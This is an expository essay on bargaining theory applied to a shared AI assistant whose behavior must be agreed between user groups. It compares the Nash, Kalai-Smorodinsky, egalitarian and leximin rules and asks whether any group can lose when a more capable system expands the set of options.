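# Can a group lose when AI becomes more capable? Monotonicity in bargaining over shared AI behavior

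## What does it mean for groups to bargain over an AI's behavior, and for its capability to grow?

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how parties with different interests can settle on one outcome when all of them must agree to it. It took its present form when the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), represented such situations as a diagram of what each party could gain and asked which point two rational parties would agree on. His examples included trade between two nations and negotiation between an employer and a union. Economists have since proposed several competing rules for choosing the point.

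An AI system with many users poses the same kind of problem. Its developer has to choose one way for it to behave with everyone, and the users disagree about what that should be. Several researchers have suggested using a bargaining rule to decide. But as AI systems become more capable, there are more options to bargain over, and under some well-regarded rules, a party can end up worse off when options are added. Economists call the property that rules this out monotonicity, and they distinguish several versions of it, some stronger than others.

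### One assistant, two groups

Suppose two groups of users, A and B, share one assistant. They agree on most of what it should do but disagree about a list of contested topics, such as controversial social questions. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey of the field by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), gives the example that some users prefer directness on such questions while others want the model to avoid harm and stereotypes. Here, group A wants direct answers and group B wants cautious ones. The assistant declines to answer on those topics until the two groups agree.

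The theory needs a number for how much each group values each possible behavior, its utility. Nash took over a result of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern: anyone whose preferences over gambles are consistent has such a number, and it values a gamble at the average of what the gamble might bring. The scale is arbitrary in the way that temperature scales are. Multiplying all of a group's utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, changes none of its preferences. Nash used this freedom to give the outcome of no agreement a utility of zero for both parties, so that every other number is a gain over having no agreement. (Treating a whole group as if it had one set of preferences is a further simplification, and with real groups a large one.)

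Each behavior the assistant could adopt is a point, with A's utility x on the horizontal axis and B's utility y on the vertical axis. These points and their random mixtures make up the feasible set S. The disagreement point d, here (0, 0), gives the utilities the groups get if they don't reach an agreement. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a survey of the theory, that reaching an agreement in S takes everyone's consent, while any single party can bring about d by refusing.

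Random mixtures make S convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of S lies inside S. Suppose the assistant had only two possible behaviors, worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the two groups. Its operator could toss a fair coin once, at deployment, to choose between them. Each group would then have an even chance of 1 or 0, which it values at ½, so the coin toss is the point (½, ½). Coins with other odds give the other points on the line between the two behaviors, and the same method works for any two points of S. The argument assumes that each group values a gamble at its average, so it does not cover a group that objects to settling a matter of principle by lot.

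A's ideal payoff is the most A could get without pushing B below its disagreement payoff. B's ideal payoff is defined the same way, and the two payoffs together form the ideal point. This point usually lies outside S, because the behavior that is best for A is rarely also best for B.

A point of S is Pareto optimal if no other feasible point is better for one group and at least as good for the other. It is weakly Pareto optimal if no feasible point is better for both. The two can differ when one group's gain is capped. Suppose S is a rectangle in which A can get anything up to 1 and B anything up to ½. The point (½, ½) is weakly Pareto optimal because B is already at its maximum, so no change can help both groups. But it is not Pareto optimal, because moving to (1, ½) would help A without hurting B.

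Some results also require the feasible set to be comprehensive, meaning that any one group's payoff can be lowered, as far as its disagreement payoff, without changing any other group's. For example, the assistant could decline some of the topics it would otherwise answer in A's style. This would lower A's payoff and leave B's unchanged. Without comprehensiveness, as Kıbrıs notes, a rule that equalizes gains can choose an outcome that is not even weakly Pareto optimal.

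The same translation works for systems other than chatbots. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, apply it to a single predictor, of income for instance, that several subpopulations have to share. A group's utility is the negative of the predictor's average loss on that group. The disagreement point comes from a crude baseline, such as predicting the overall mean for everyone, and each group's ideal payoff comes from the best predictor for that group. Their setting doesn't allow choosing between predictors by coin toss, so they had to prove that, under mild conditions on the loss and the class of predictors, filling in the set of attainable losses to make it convex adds no new Pareto optimal points.

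### Three rules for picking a compromise

A bargaining solution, or rule, takes any feasible set and disagreement point and returns one feasible point. The table shows the three rules that matter most here, which differ in which quantities are compared. In it, xᵢ is what group i gets, dᵢ is its disagreement payoff and aᵢ is its ideal payoff. The last column covers two groups, A and B, with disagreement payoffs of zero and ideal payoffs of a and b.

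| Rule | What it maximizes, among points where no group falls below d | Two groups, d = (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | the product of the gains, (x₁ − d₁) × … × (xₙ − dₙ) | the point with the largest x × y |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky (KS) | the smallest of the ratios (xᵢ − dᵢ) / (aᵢ − dᵢ) | the highest point with x/a = y/b |
| Egalitarian | the smallest of the gains xᵢ − dᵢ | the highest point with x = y |

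On the diagram, the KS solution is where a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point leaves S. The egalitarian solution is where a 45-degree line from the same starting point leaves S. The Nash solution is where the edge of S touches the highest curve of constant product.

Kıbrıs computes all three for a country negotiating its entry into the European Union, where the two sides bargain over a tariff rate t between 0 and 1. The Union's utility is 1 − t and the country's is √t. The same utility functions can describe the two groups bargaining over the assistant. Let t be the share of contested topics on which it answers cautiously, as B wants, with direct answers on the rest, and suppose that neither group values an answer in the other's style. A cares about all the topics equally, so its utility is 1 − t. B cares about some topics far more than others and gets those first,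 so we can represent its utility as √t. A quarter of the topics then gives B half of its maximum utility.

The Nash solution maximizes (1 − t)√t. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − t = 2t, so t = 1/3 and the utilities are (0.67, 0.58). From there, shifting one more topic in a hundred from one style to the other raises one group's gain and lowers the other's by about 1.5 percent each. Generally, along a smooth edge, the Nash solution is the point where the percentage gain from a small shift equals the percentage loss.

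Each group could get 1 if it alone chose the AI's behavior, so the ideal point is (1, 1) and KS selects the t where 1 − t = √t. Writing s for √t, this is s² + s − 1 = 0, which gives s = 0.62 and t = 0.38. Both groups get 0.62. The egalitarian rule equalizes the groups' gains, so it selects the same point here because their ideal payoffs are equal.

The two rules give different results when the ideal payoffs differ. Suppose we measure A's utility in units half the size, so that it becomes 2(1 − t), and leave B's unchanged.

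| Rule | Share of topics answered B's way | Utilities (A, B) | Share after doubling A's numbers | Utilities (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.33 | (0.67, 0.58) | 0.33 | (1.33, 0.58) |
| KS | 0.38 | (0.62, 0.62) | 0.38 | (1.24, 0.62) |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | (0.62, 0.62) | 0.61 | (0.78, 0.78) |

Under Nash and KS the assistant behaves exactly as before, a property economists call scale invariance. Under the egalitarian rule B's share of the topics rises from 38 to 61 percent, because the rule treats A's larger numbers as larger gains and gives A fewer topics to equalize gains. That makes sense if the utilities are on a common scale and A really does gain twice as much from each topic, but not if the doubling was only a change of units, because then A's actual gains haven't changed.

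Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, derives the same (0.67, 0.58) and 0.62 for two people dividing a pie, but mistakenly states that KS gives up scale invariance. The KS formula divides each party's gain by the largest gain that party could have had, so the units cancel.

The gap between Nash and KS is small in the √t example, but it can be much larger. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, found the two-party problem where they lie furthest apart, after rescaling so that each party's ideal payoff is 1. It is the set with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (½, 1) and (1, 0). Nash picks (½, 1), which gives one party its ideal payoff, while KS picks (⅔, ⅔). The distance between these points is about six times the distance in the √t example, so on some problems the choice of rule substantially affects what each party gets.

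All these formulas use the groups' true utilities, which a group may have reason to misstate. If B claimed to care about every topic equally, the Nash rule would give B half the topics instead of a third. Kıbrıs models this as a game and finds that overstating in this way is B's best move whatever A reports. Cai and colleagues describe separate research on how to get honest reports when groups know their answers will shape a model. The comparison of rules below does not address misreporting.

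### Proposals for AI, and what a rule is for

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make the most explicit case for bargaining as a standard for AI behavior. They start from contractualism, the view in moral philosophy that the right decision is one the affected people would agree to under suitable conditions. They suggest using the Nash product to define this agreement precisely, and mention equal ratios of gains, the KS idea, as an alternative. No system could compute the ideal agreement for every decision, so theirs would approximate it with methods that need less computation, from fixed rules to a simulated negotiation, and spend more effort where greater accuracy justifies it.

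Other researchers have applied bargaining formulas closer to the training process. Cai and colleagues describe methods that combine the utilities of conflicting groups through welfare or bargaining objectives, and they warn that how such a method behaves depends strongly on which objective its designers choose. According to *Negotiative Alignment* (2025), which draws on urban studies, formal bargaining was still uncommon in early 2025. Methods for "pluralistic" alignment, which try to represent a range of views instead of seeking a consensus as older methods did, usually did not include a bargaining procedure between groups.

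*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies generative models repeatedly retrained on their own outputs, after users with different tastes have picked the outputs they like. When those tastes are distinct enough, the model settles into a mixture that matches a weighted Nash bargaining solution, even though no one bargained. In this solution, each group's gain is raised to a power that reflects the group's influence.

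That result describes where a process ends up, and bargaining theory has always been partly descriptive. Nash meant the product rule as an account of what two rational bargainers would expect to get. Howard Raiffa proposed the KS point in 1953, more than twenty years before Kalai and Smorodinsky gave it its axioms. He meant it as a guide for an impartial arbitrator, as Roth (1979) recounts in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*. The arbitrator's reading is the useful one for a shared assistant, because a developer, a regulator or the groups themselves have to decide which rule they should want. Real groups may well bargain their way to a different point. That would count against the rule as a prediction, but much less as a recommendation.

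### A more capable system as a larger set

*Negotiative Alignment* also criticizes bargaining models as static because they typically assume fixed fairness constraints and do not adjust each party's influence as disagreements change. Bargaining theory can still represent growth in capability with one more set. Suppose the developer replaces the assistant with a more capable one. In the diagram, the feasible set grows from S to T, which contains every point of S and some new ones, while the disagreement point stays where it was. This is called an expansion. Whether actual AI upgrades keep every old option open is an empirical question. The disagreement point has to stay fixed because otherwise a group might lose just from having a worse fallback, and we could not distinguish that loss from one caused by the bargaining rule.

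The old compromise is still available in T. If the rule always picks a weakly Pareto optimal point, the new compromise cannot be worse for every group, since the old one would then be better for all of them. So at least one group does at least as well as before, and any loss comes from how the rule distributes the benefits of the upgrade.

What a group would like is an assurance that the loss never falls on it. Such assurances entered the theory with Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. Nash had singled out the product rule by listing four properties, called axioms, and proving that no other rule has them all. One of the four requires that an agreement stand when other options disappear and it remains possible. Kalai and Smorodinsky dropped that axiom and put a monotonicity condition in its place, and for two parties the only rule that then fits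 is KS. Three versions of the condition are in use:

| Condition | Expansions it applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Strong monotonicity | all of them | no group loses |
| Individual monotonicity, for a given group | those that leave the ideal payoffs of all the other groups unchanged | that group does not lose |
| Restricted monotonicity | those that leave every ideal payoff unchanged | no group loses |

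Individual monotonicity, the condition Kalai and Smorodinsky used, guarantees that a group won't lose from an upgrade if the other groups' ideal payoffs stay the same. If an upgrade raises A's ideal payoff and leaves B's unchanged, the condition protects A but not B.

Each condition in the table implies the one beneath it. A rule under which nobody ever loses satisfies individual monotonicity, which rules out losses in fewer cases. Individual monotonicity protects each group when the others' ideal payoffs are unchanged, so if an expansion leaves every ideal payoff unchanged, nobody loses. Roth observes that Kalai and Smorodinsky's proof requires only the weakest of these conditions.

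A single upgrade is enough to show that the converse implications fail. Suppose the old assistant can give both groups 1 at the same time, so that S is a square with its far corner at (1, 1). All the rules discussed so far pick that corner. The upgrade adds one behavior, worth 2 to A and 0 to B. When mixtures are included, T has corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). A's ideal payoff has doubled to 2, and B's is still 1.

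The egalitarian rule still selects (1, 1). KS now selects (1.33, 0.67), the point where A gets twice what B gets. B's gain falls by a third, so KS violates strong monotonicity. A, the group that individual monotonicity covers here, gets more than before.

Satisfying restricted monotonicity while violating individual monotonicity takes a rule that nobody would propose. Suppose each group's gain is inversely proportional to its ideal payoff, so a group that could have had more gets less. If the set of possible payoffs grows but the ideal point stays fixed, the rule's outcome moves outward along the same line and neither group loses, as restricted monotonicity requires. But the upgrade raises A's ideal payoff and no one else's, which tilts the line. The rule then picks (½, 1), and A loses half its gain.

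The Nash solution also stays at (1, 1) in this example, but that doesn't show it is monotonic. A monotonicity condition has to hold for every pair of sets it applies to, and Kıbrıs reports that the Nash solution fails even the restricted version.

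## Why can the Nash solution leave a group worse off?

In the last example, the Nash solution did not change because the added behavior was worth nothing to B. Adding a behavior that B likes fairly well can do B more harm.

### One added behavior

Suppose the old assistant has two behaviors worth considering on the contested topics. Cautious answers with suggestions for further reading are worth ½ to A and 1 to B. Blunt answers are worth 1 to A and 0 to B. With mixtures and free disposal, S has corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (½, 1) and (1, 0). Steinerberger found that Nash and KS lie furthest apart on this set. The upgraded assistant can also give direct answers with accurate context, which are worth 1 to A and ⅔ to B, so T has the corners of S plus (1, ⅔).

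In S, the Nash solution is (½, 1), where the product of the gains is ½. Along the edge from there to (1, 0), B gets y = 2(1 − x), so the product is 2x(1 − x), which falls as x rises above ½. In T, the edge from (½, 1) runs to (1, ⅔), and B gets y = 4/3 − 2x/3. The product rises steadily along this edge from ½ to ⅔, so the Nash solution moves to (1, ⅔).

| Rule | Old assistant (A, B) | Upgraded assistant (A, B) |
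|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.50, 1.00) | (1.00, 0.67) |
| KS and egalitarian | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.80, 0.80) |

Under the Nash solution, A's gain doubles and B loses a third of what it had. Both groups gain under the other two rules, which give the same result here because the ideal payoffs are equal.

B's loss is odd because the upgrade didn't reduce the most B can get at any level of A's payoff. If A gets ½ or less, B can still get 1. If A gets ¾, the most B can get rises from ½ to 5/6, and if A gets 1, it rises from 0 to ⅔. Both ideal payoffs are still 1, so even restricted monotonicity, the weakest of the three conditions, requires that nobody lose. The Nash solution therefore fails all three.

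### Why a better option for B can cost B

The Nash solution weighs one group's percentage gain against the other's percentage loss, a standard that *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) applies to learning algorithms. At (½, 1), a one percent gain for A is 0.005. With the old assistant, giving A that much more lowers B's payoff by 0.01, which is also one percent, so the Nash solution is (½, 1). With the upgraded assistant, the same gain for A lowers B's payoff by only a third of a percent. The Nash solution therefore shifts in A's favor until a one percent gain for A again means a one percent loss for B, which in T happens at (1, ⅔). The calculation uses neither B's ideal payoff nor B's previous payoff.

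Varying how much B likes the new behavior shows how perverse this gets. Suppose the behavior is worth 1 to A and q to B, so that q = ⅔ in the example above.

| Value of the new behavior to B (q) | Nash (A, B) | KS (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 1.00) | (0.67, 0.67) |
| ⅓ | (0.63, 0.83) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| ½ | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| ⅔ | (1.00, 0.67) | (0.80, 0.80) |
| 5/6 | (1.00, 0.83) | (0.88, 0.88) |
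| 1 | (1.00, 1.00) | (1.00, 1.00) |

Up to q = ⅔, B's payoff under Nash is 1 − q/2, so B's payoff falls as B comes to like the new behavior more. Above ⅔, the assistant adopts the new behavior and B gets q, which is below B's old payoff of 1 until q reaches 1. If the developer tried to make direct answers more acceptable to B and got as far as q = ½, B would have been better off without the effort.

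### The objection of 1975

Kalai and Smorodinsky raised this problem with the Nash solution when they proposed their own rule. Rachmilevitch states the objection in general form in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*. If the feasible set expands so that the second party's maximum payoff rises for every payoff to the first, the second party has grounds to ask for more, but the Nash solution can give it less.

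Their numerical example is less extreme than the one above but in one respect more damaging. Deng (2014) retells it in *A Solution to Bargaining Problem on Divisible Goods*, with payoffs from 0 to 100. At first, the best available outcomes lie on the lines from (0, 100) to (75, 75) and from there to (100, 0). The situation is symmetric, so the Nash solution selects (75, 75). After the expansion, the best outcomes lie on a single line from (0, 100) to (100, 70), and the Nash solution selects (100, 70), which leaves the second party 5 worse off.

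A defender of the Nash solution could reply that B had been doing too well in the S-to-T example. B was getting its ideal payoff while A got half of its own, and Steinerberger comments that the Nash solution in S perhaps overemphasizes B's advantage. B could not get more than 1, so the only outcome in T that avoided a loss for B without hurting A was the old one, and A would have gained nothing from the upgrade. This reply doesn't work for the 1975 example, where the two parties started out equal and the expansion made it possible for both to gain. The KS solution, for instance, would have given them (76.9, 76.9).

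Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, give a case of similar size, in which the Nash solution moves from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65). The KS solution stays at (0.7, 0.7), so it avoids the loss, but neither party gains from the expansion.

### How much a group can lose

These losses have limits, which follow from an inequality about the Nash solution. Set every disagreement payoff to zero, let p be the Nash solution of T for n groups, and let x be any other point of T. Now mix the two, choosing x with a small probability ε and p otherwise. Group i's gain changes from pᵢ to pᵢ + ε(xᵢ − pᵢ), a proportional change of ε(xᵢ/pᵢ − 1). For small ε, the proportional change in the product is approximately the sum of these changes. The sum can't be positive, because the mixture is feasible and p already has the largest product. Therefore

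x₁/p₁ + x₂/p₂ + … + xₙ/pₙ ≤ n.

Nash used the two-party case in his original proof, and *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (2015) uses the general one. Researchers who study how to divide network capacity call a point with this property proportionally fair. *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) notes that this point is the Nash solution on convex sets of positive utilities.

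The inequality also limits how much a group can lose. Let x be the agreement from before the upgrade, which is still feasible in T. The terms xᵢ/pᵢ are nonnegative and sum to at most n, so each is at most n, and pᵢ is at least xᵢ/n. Each of the n groups therefore keeps at least 1/n of its former gain, so with two groups, neither loses more than half.

A group can come very close to losing that much. Suppose the old assistant can give A at most 0.02 and B at most 1, and can give both maximums at once, so the Nash solution is (0.02, 1). If an upgrade adds a behavior worth (1, 0), the Nash solution becomes (0.50, 0.51), and B loses 49 percent of what it had.

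That upgrade raised A's ideal payoff from 0.02 to 1. When no ideal payoff changes, the limit is tighter. Applying the inequality to the point of the feasible set that gives group i its ideal payoff aᵢ shows that aᵢ/pᵢ is at most n, so the Nash solution gives each group at least 1/n of its ideal payoff. For two parties this property is called midpoint domination, and Rachmilevitch credits Joel Sobel with proving it in 1981. Each party gets at least what it would expect from a coin toss that gives the winner its ideal payoff and the loser its disagreement payoff.

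With two groups, A had at least half of its ideal payoff before the upgrade and can have at most all of it afterward, so the ratio of A's old gain to its new one is at least ½. The ratios for A and B add up to at most 2, so B's ratio is at most 3/2, and B keeps at least two thirds of its old gain. In the S-to-T example B keeps exactly two thirds, so no better guarantee is possible.

The same argument for n groups gives n/(n² − n + 1), since each of the other groups contributes at least 1/n to the sum.

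| Number of groups | Least share of its gain a group keeps, any expansion | The same, if no ideal payoff changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 43% |
| 5 | 20% | 24% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% |

The figures in the last column are also attainable. Suppose three groups bargain over the set with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, 1), plus everything free disposal adds. The Nash solution is (⅓, ⅓, 1). If an upgrade adds a behavior worth (1, 1, 3/7), the Nash solution moves there, and the third group's payoff drops from 1 to 0.43. Fixed ideal payoffs protect a group substantially when there are two groups but hardly at all when there are ten, because many groups can each make a large percentage gain from one group's loss.

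With two groups, if A's gain is multiplied by g, B keeps at least g/(2g − 1) of its own, so B can lose a lot only if A gains a lot. In the 1975 example, A's gain rose from 75 to 100, a factor of 4/3, so B was certain to keep at least 80 percent of its gain, or 60. It got 70. Deng also considers an expansion that adds only a single outcome, (100, p), and its mixtures with the old ones. At p = 60, the Nash solution moves to the new outcome, and B gets exactly the guaranteed minimum.

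A developer will usually make more than one upgrade, but the same limits apply to the whole sequence if every upgrade is an expansion. Every earlier agreement is then still feasible, so the inequality applies to each of them directly. However many upgrades there are, a group keeps at least 1/n of its payoff from the best agreement it ever had. For two groups with fixed ideal payoffs, the two-thirds limit also covers the whole sequence, so B can't lose a third each time.

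### The case for the Nash solution

Despite these losses, the case for the Nash solution is unusually strong, because it is the only rule with all four properties that Nash listed: Pareto optimality, scale invariance, symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Symmetry means that the parties get equal payoffs if swapping any two of them leaves the feasible set and the disagreement point unchanged. Independence is the axiom about deleted options that Kalai and Smorodinsky dropped.

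For the proof, we use scale invariance to choose units in which the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the Nash solution is (1, 1). The inequality from the last section then becomes x + y ≤ 2, so the feasible set fits inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). *Bargaining Solutions* (Demuynck, 2026) works through this step in detail. The triangle is symmetric, so its outcome must be (1, 1) by symmetry and Pareto optimality. If we remove the points that weren't in the original set, (1, 1) remains, so by independence it must also be the outcome of the original problem.

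If we keep the other three properties, independence is therefore incompatible with monotonicity, because the four together leave only the Nash solution.

The proof also shows why B loses. The old set S is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), minus every outcome worth more than 1 to B. In the full triangle, (½, 1) is an even compromise in which each group gets half of its ideal payoff. Independence requires the same outcome after the deletion, although B now gets its maximum available payoff and A still gets only half of its own. The new set T is also part of a larger triangle, with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 4/3), where the even compromise is (1, ⅔). So in both cases the Nash solution gives each group half of the ideal payoff it would have in the larger triangle. B loses because its ideal payoff falls from 2 in the first triangle to 4/3 in the second, while A's doubles,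 even though neither assistant could ever give B either amount.

Critics of independence have this kind of deletion in mind. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected to the axiom in 1957. *Independence and Implementation* (2011) quotes the economist William Thomson, who later wrote that he thinks one can make a convincing case that the axiom ignores too much. In one of Thomson's examples, the deletion removes every option that would give one party more than the chosen outcome does and the other party less. Losing those options seems relevant to what the first party can reasonably claim, but a rule that satisfies independence must still give the same outcome.

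Nash had two arguments for the axiom. The first is that if two rational people would agree on an outcome from the larger set, they should also be willing to agree in advance not to pursue any option outside the smaller set. This is persuasive if the outcome was fair for reasons unrelated to the deleted options, but much less so if it was fair partly because B was giving up the chance to get 2.

His second argument, as Thomson reports it, is that people bargaining usually don't know exactly which options are available, and a proposed compromise is compared only with others fairly similar to it. This seems to describe the developer's position well. The developer can compare the assistant's current behavior with nearby variants and check whether one group's percentage gain exceeds the other's percentage loss. To apply KS, the developer would have to know the best possible behavior for each group,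 which may be something nobody has built or would want to deploy. Kapeller and Steinerberger quote Thomson's view that economists probably adopted the Nash solution more because it is easy to calculate than because of its axioms.

Another defense of the Nash solution starts from the guarantee that each party gets at least half of its ideal payoff. Hervé Moulin proved in 1983 that Nash is the only two-party rule that combines this guarantee with independence. Rachmilevitch calls this probably the simplest and most elegant derivation of the rule. Two groups that insist on both properties therefore have to accept that one of them may lose up to half of its gain after an upgrade.

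Groups might also end up at the Nash solution without anyone choosing it for them. Kıbrıs describes a model in which two parties take turns proposing how to divide a good, and the more patient they are, the closer the result comes to the Nash solution. If real groups bargained like this, an upgrade could reduce one group's gain even if the developer had no rule. It is less clear whether they would. Steinerberger cites experimental evidence from Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello that people prefer outcomes closer to KS.

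A rule can satisfy both independence and monotonicity if we drop one of the other properties. A rule that always favors the same group satisfies both but violates symmetry. The egalitarian rule also satisfies both and treats the groups alike, but it is not scale invariant, so using it requires a way to compare one group's gains with another's.

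## What does the egalitarian solution guarantee, and what does it cost?

Under the egalitarian solution, no group loses when the set of feasible outcomes expands. If every group gained e with the old assistant, it is still feasible for every group to gain e after the upgrade, so the highest feasible equal gain is at least e. The rule therefore satisfies strong monotonicity for any number of groups and any sequence of upgrades.

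Chen and Maskin (1999), in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, give two reasons for wanting a guarantee of this kind. They study two agents who divide a stock of inputs, and they require that better technology harm neither agent. If the agents are partners in a joint enterprise, fairness may require that both benefit from an improvement. And if one agent can damage the other's technology, a rule that lets improvements in that technology hurt the first agent gives it a motive to do so.

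### Why there is only one such rule

Groups that insist on the guarantee have almost no choice of rule. This result goes back to *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977), which also derives the egalitarian rule from a requirement about negotiating in stages. In the version Kıbrıs proves, the egalitarian rule is the only one that is weakly Pareto optimal, symmetric, translation invariant and strongly monotonic. Translation invariance means that adding a constant to all of a group's utilities, including its disagreement payoff, adds the same constant to what the group gets. It is the part of scale invariance that concerns the zero point of the scale, not the size of its units.

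In the proof for two groups, translation invariance lets us set the disagreement point at (0, 0). Let (e, e) be the egalitarian solution of S, and consider the square in which each group can get anything up to e. The square is symmetric, so a rule that satisfies symmetry and weak Pareto optimality must pick its far corner, (e, e). S contains the square, so by strong monotonicity each group gets at least e in S. If (e, e) is Pareto optimal in S, no other feasible point gives both groups at least e, so the rule must pick (e, e) in S too.

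The remaining case is a set in which (e, e) is only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that one group could get more without the other getting less. For example, if A can get anything up to 2 and B anything up to 1, the set is a rectangle and e is 1. Suppose a rule gives A part of the extra and picks (1.5, 1), and an upgrade then adds a behavior worth 1.25 to both groups. In the larger set, (1.25, 1.25) is Pareto optimal because A can get more only if B gets less. By the first part of the proof, the rule must pick that point, so A's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.25, which strong monotonicity forbids. If the rule gives A any amount above 1, we can choose a new behavior that produces the same contradiction, so the rule must give A exactly 1.

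If we drop the symmetry requirement, we get a larger family of solutions, which Kalai calls proportional. A proportional solution uses the same ratio of gains in every bargaining problem, such as two to one, and picks the highest feasible point with that ratio. The one-line proof works for any fixed ratio.

Proportional rules can also be derived without assuming strong monotonicity. Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, restates a theorem of Kalai's, improved by Alvin Roth in 1979, about rules that satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives and a form of individual monotonicity. Such a rule is proportional if it also gives every group something, multiplies the outcome by k when all payoffs are multiplied by k, and responds to small changes in the feasible set with small changes in the outcome. Under these conditions,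 groups that want both axioms also get strong monotonicity, but their rule depends on how they measure their utilities.

Carvalho's new result is that the condition about small changes is needed only for feasible sets whose edge has a horizontal or vertical stretch. The egalitarian rule also looks worst on those sets.

### Waste

In the rectangle above, A can have 2 while B has 1, so the groups have no conflict. The assistant might, for example, answer A's questions directly on topics that B doesn't care about. The egalitarian rule still picks (1, 1), a choice philosophers call levelling down. If A values all those topics equally, the assistant has to decline questions on half of them, even though answering would not make B worse off.

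The waste has no upper limit. If A could get 100 in this example, it would still get 1. More groups make it worse, because a single group with little to gain limits what all the others get. If nine groups could get 10 each and a tenth could get at most 1, all ten would get 1. Once B has reached its maximum, later upgrades that raise only what A could get don't change what A does get. Strong monotonicity allows this because it requires only that no group loses.

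Kıbrıs notes that the egalitarian rule is fully Pareto optimal on strictly comprehensive sets. The edge of such a set has no horizontal or vertical stretches, so if one group gives up a little, the other can always gain something. Carvalho considers this the natural case when the parties bargain over a good they all want more of. The assumption seems less natural for a shared assistant, since a behavior can please A without mattering to B.

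Even where the assumption holds, the egalitarian solution can require one group to give up a lot so that the other gains a little. Suppose B could get 1.1 instead of 1 if A gave up everything, so that the top edge of the rectangle becomes a line from (0, 1.1) to (2, 1). The egalitarian solution is now about (1.05, 1.05). Compared with (2, 1), A gives up about 0.95 so that B can gain about 0.05. Both points are Pareto optimal, so whether that exchange is worth making depends on how much priority the worse-off group deserves.

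### Why the waste can't be repaired

The obvious fix is the leximin solution, which lets A keep gaining after B has reached its limit. In *Truncated Leximin solutions*, Driesen (2016) describes how to construct it for any number of groups. All payoffs rise equally until some group can gain no more. That group's payoff is then held fixed while the others continue to rise, and the process repeats until no one can gain. Driesen connects the rule with John Rawls's difference principle, which accepts inequalities only if they benefit the less advantaged. In the rectangle, leximin picks (2, 1), which leaves no available gain unused.

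It also gives up the guarantee, as does every other rule that avoids waste. Suppose a second assistant has the mirror image of the first rectangle, so that A can get up to 1 and B up to 2. A Pareto optimal rule has to pick (2, 1) for the first assistant and (1, 2) for the second, because each rectangle has only one Pareto optimal point. Now suppose a later model can do everything that either assistant could. Its feasible set has corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2), and contains both rectangles. Strong monotonicity requires that A get at least 2, as it did with the first assistant, and that B get at least 2, as it did with the second. But the two groups can get at most 3 in total, so no rule can be both fully Pareto optimal and strongly monotonic.

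This argument doesn't assume symmetry or anything about units, so it also applies to rules that openly favor one group. Serial dictatorship, which maximizes A's payoff first and then B's, is not strongly monotonic, although Kıbrıs mistakenly lists it as such. It picks (1, 2) in the second rectangle and (2, 1) in the larger set, so B's payoff falls by half.

| Feasible set | Egalitarian (A, B) | Leximin (A, B) |
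|---|---|---|
| A up to 2, B up to 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| A up to 1, B up to 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Both rectangles and their mixtures | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| First rectangle plus a behavior worth (0, 1.1) | (1.05, 1.05) | (1.05, 1.05) |

Under leximin, A falls from 2 to 1.5 when the model that combines both replaces the first assistant. The last row is more troubling, because A loses almost half its gain so that B can get another 0.05. The upgrade there adds only one behavior, which is worth nothing to A and slightly more to B than anything B had before. If A's maximum were 10 instead of 2, A would fall from 10 to 1.09. With two groups, the Nash solution never takes more than half of a group's gain, and in this example it stays at (2, 1). KS moves only to (1.83, 1.01). So a rule designed to favor the worst-off can produce far larger losses than the Nash solution, which Kalai and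 Smorodinsky objected to.

Leximin still gives a weaker guarantee. It starts from the egalitarian solution, which never falls as the AI becomes more capable, and only raises payoffs from there. A group can therefore lose what it had above the equal gain but never the equal gain itself, and the payoff of the worst-off group never goes down. The developer could tell A in advance that it might later lose anything above the equal gain. For two groups, leximin also satisfies individual monotonicity, so A's payoff can't fall as long as B's ideal payoff stays the same. In the last row, B's ideal payoff rose from 1 to 1.1, which was enough to let A's payoff fall.

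Driesen's main result describes some rules in between. Only leximin and capped versions of it satisfy three properties together: the groups' names don't matter, a form of individual monotonicity holds, and the rule is consistent, which means that if some groups take their payoffs and leave, the remaining groups get what they had before. In a capped version, each group gets its leximin payoff or a fixed amount α, whichever is smaller. A low cap limits how far a group can fall, but it wastes everything above the cap.

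### A common scale

Guaranteeing that no group loses when AI becomes more capable requires accepting some waste, even when everyone agrees on how to measure utility. The egalitarian rule also requires the groups' gains to be comparable, and any other acceptable rule with this guarantee needs some comparison of this kind.

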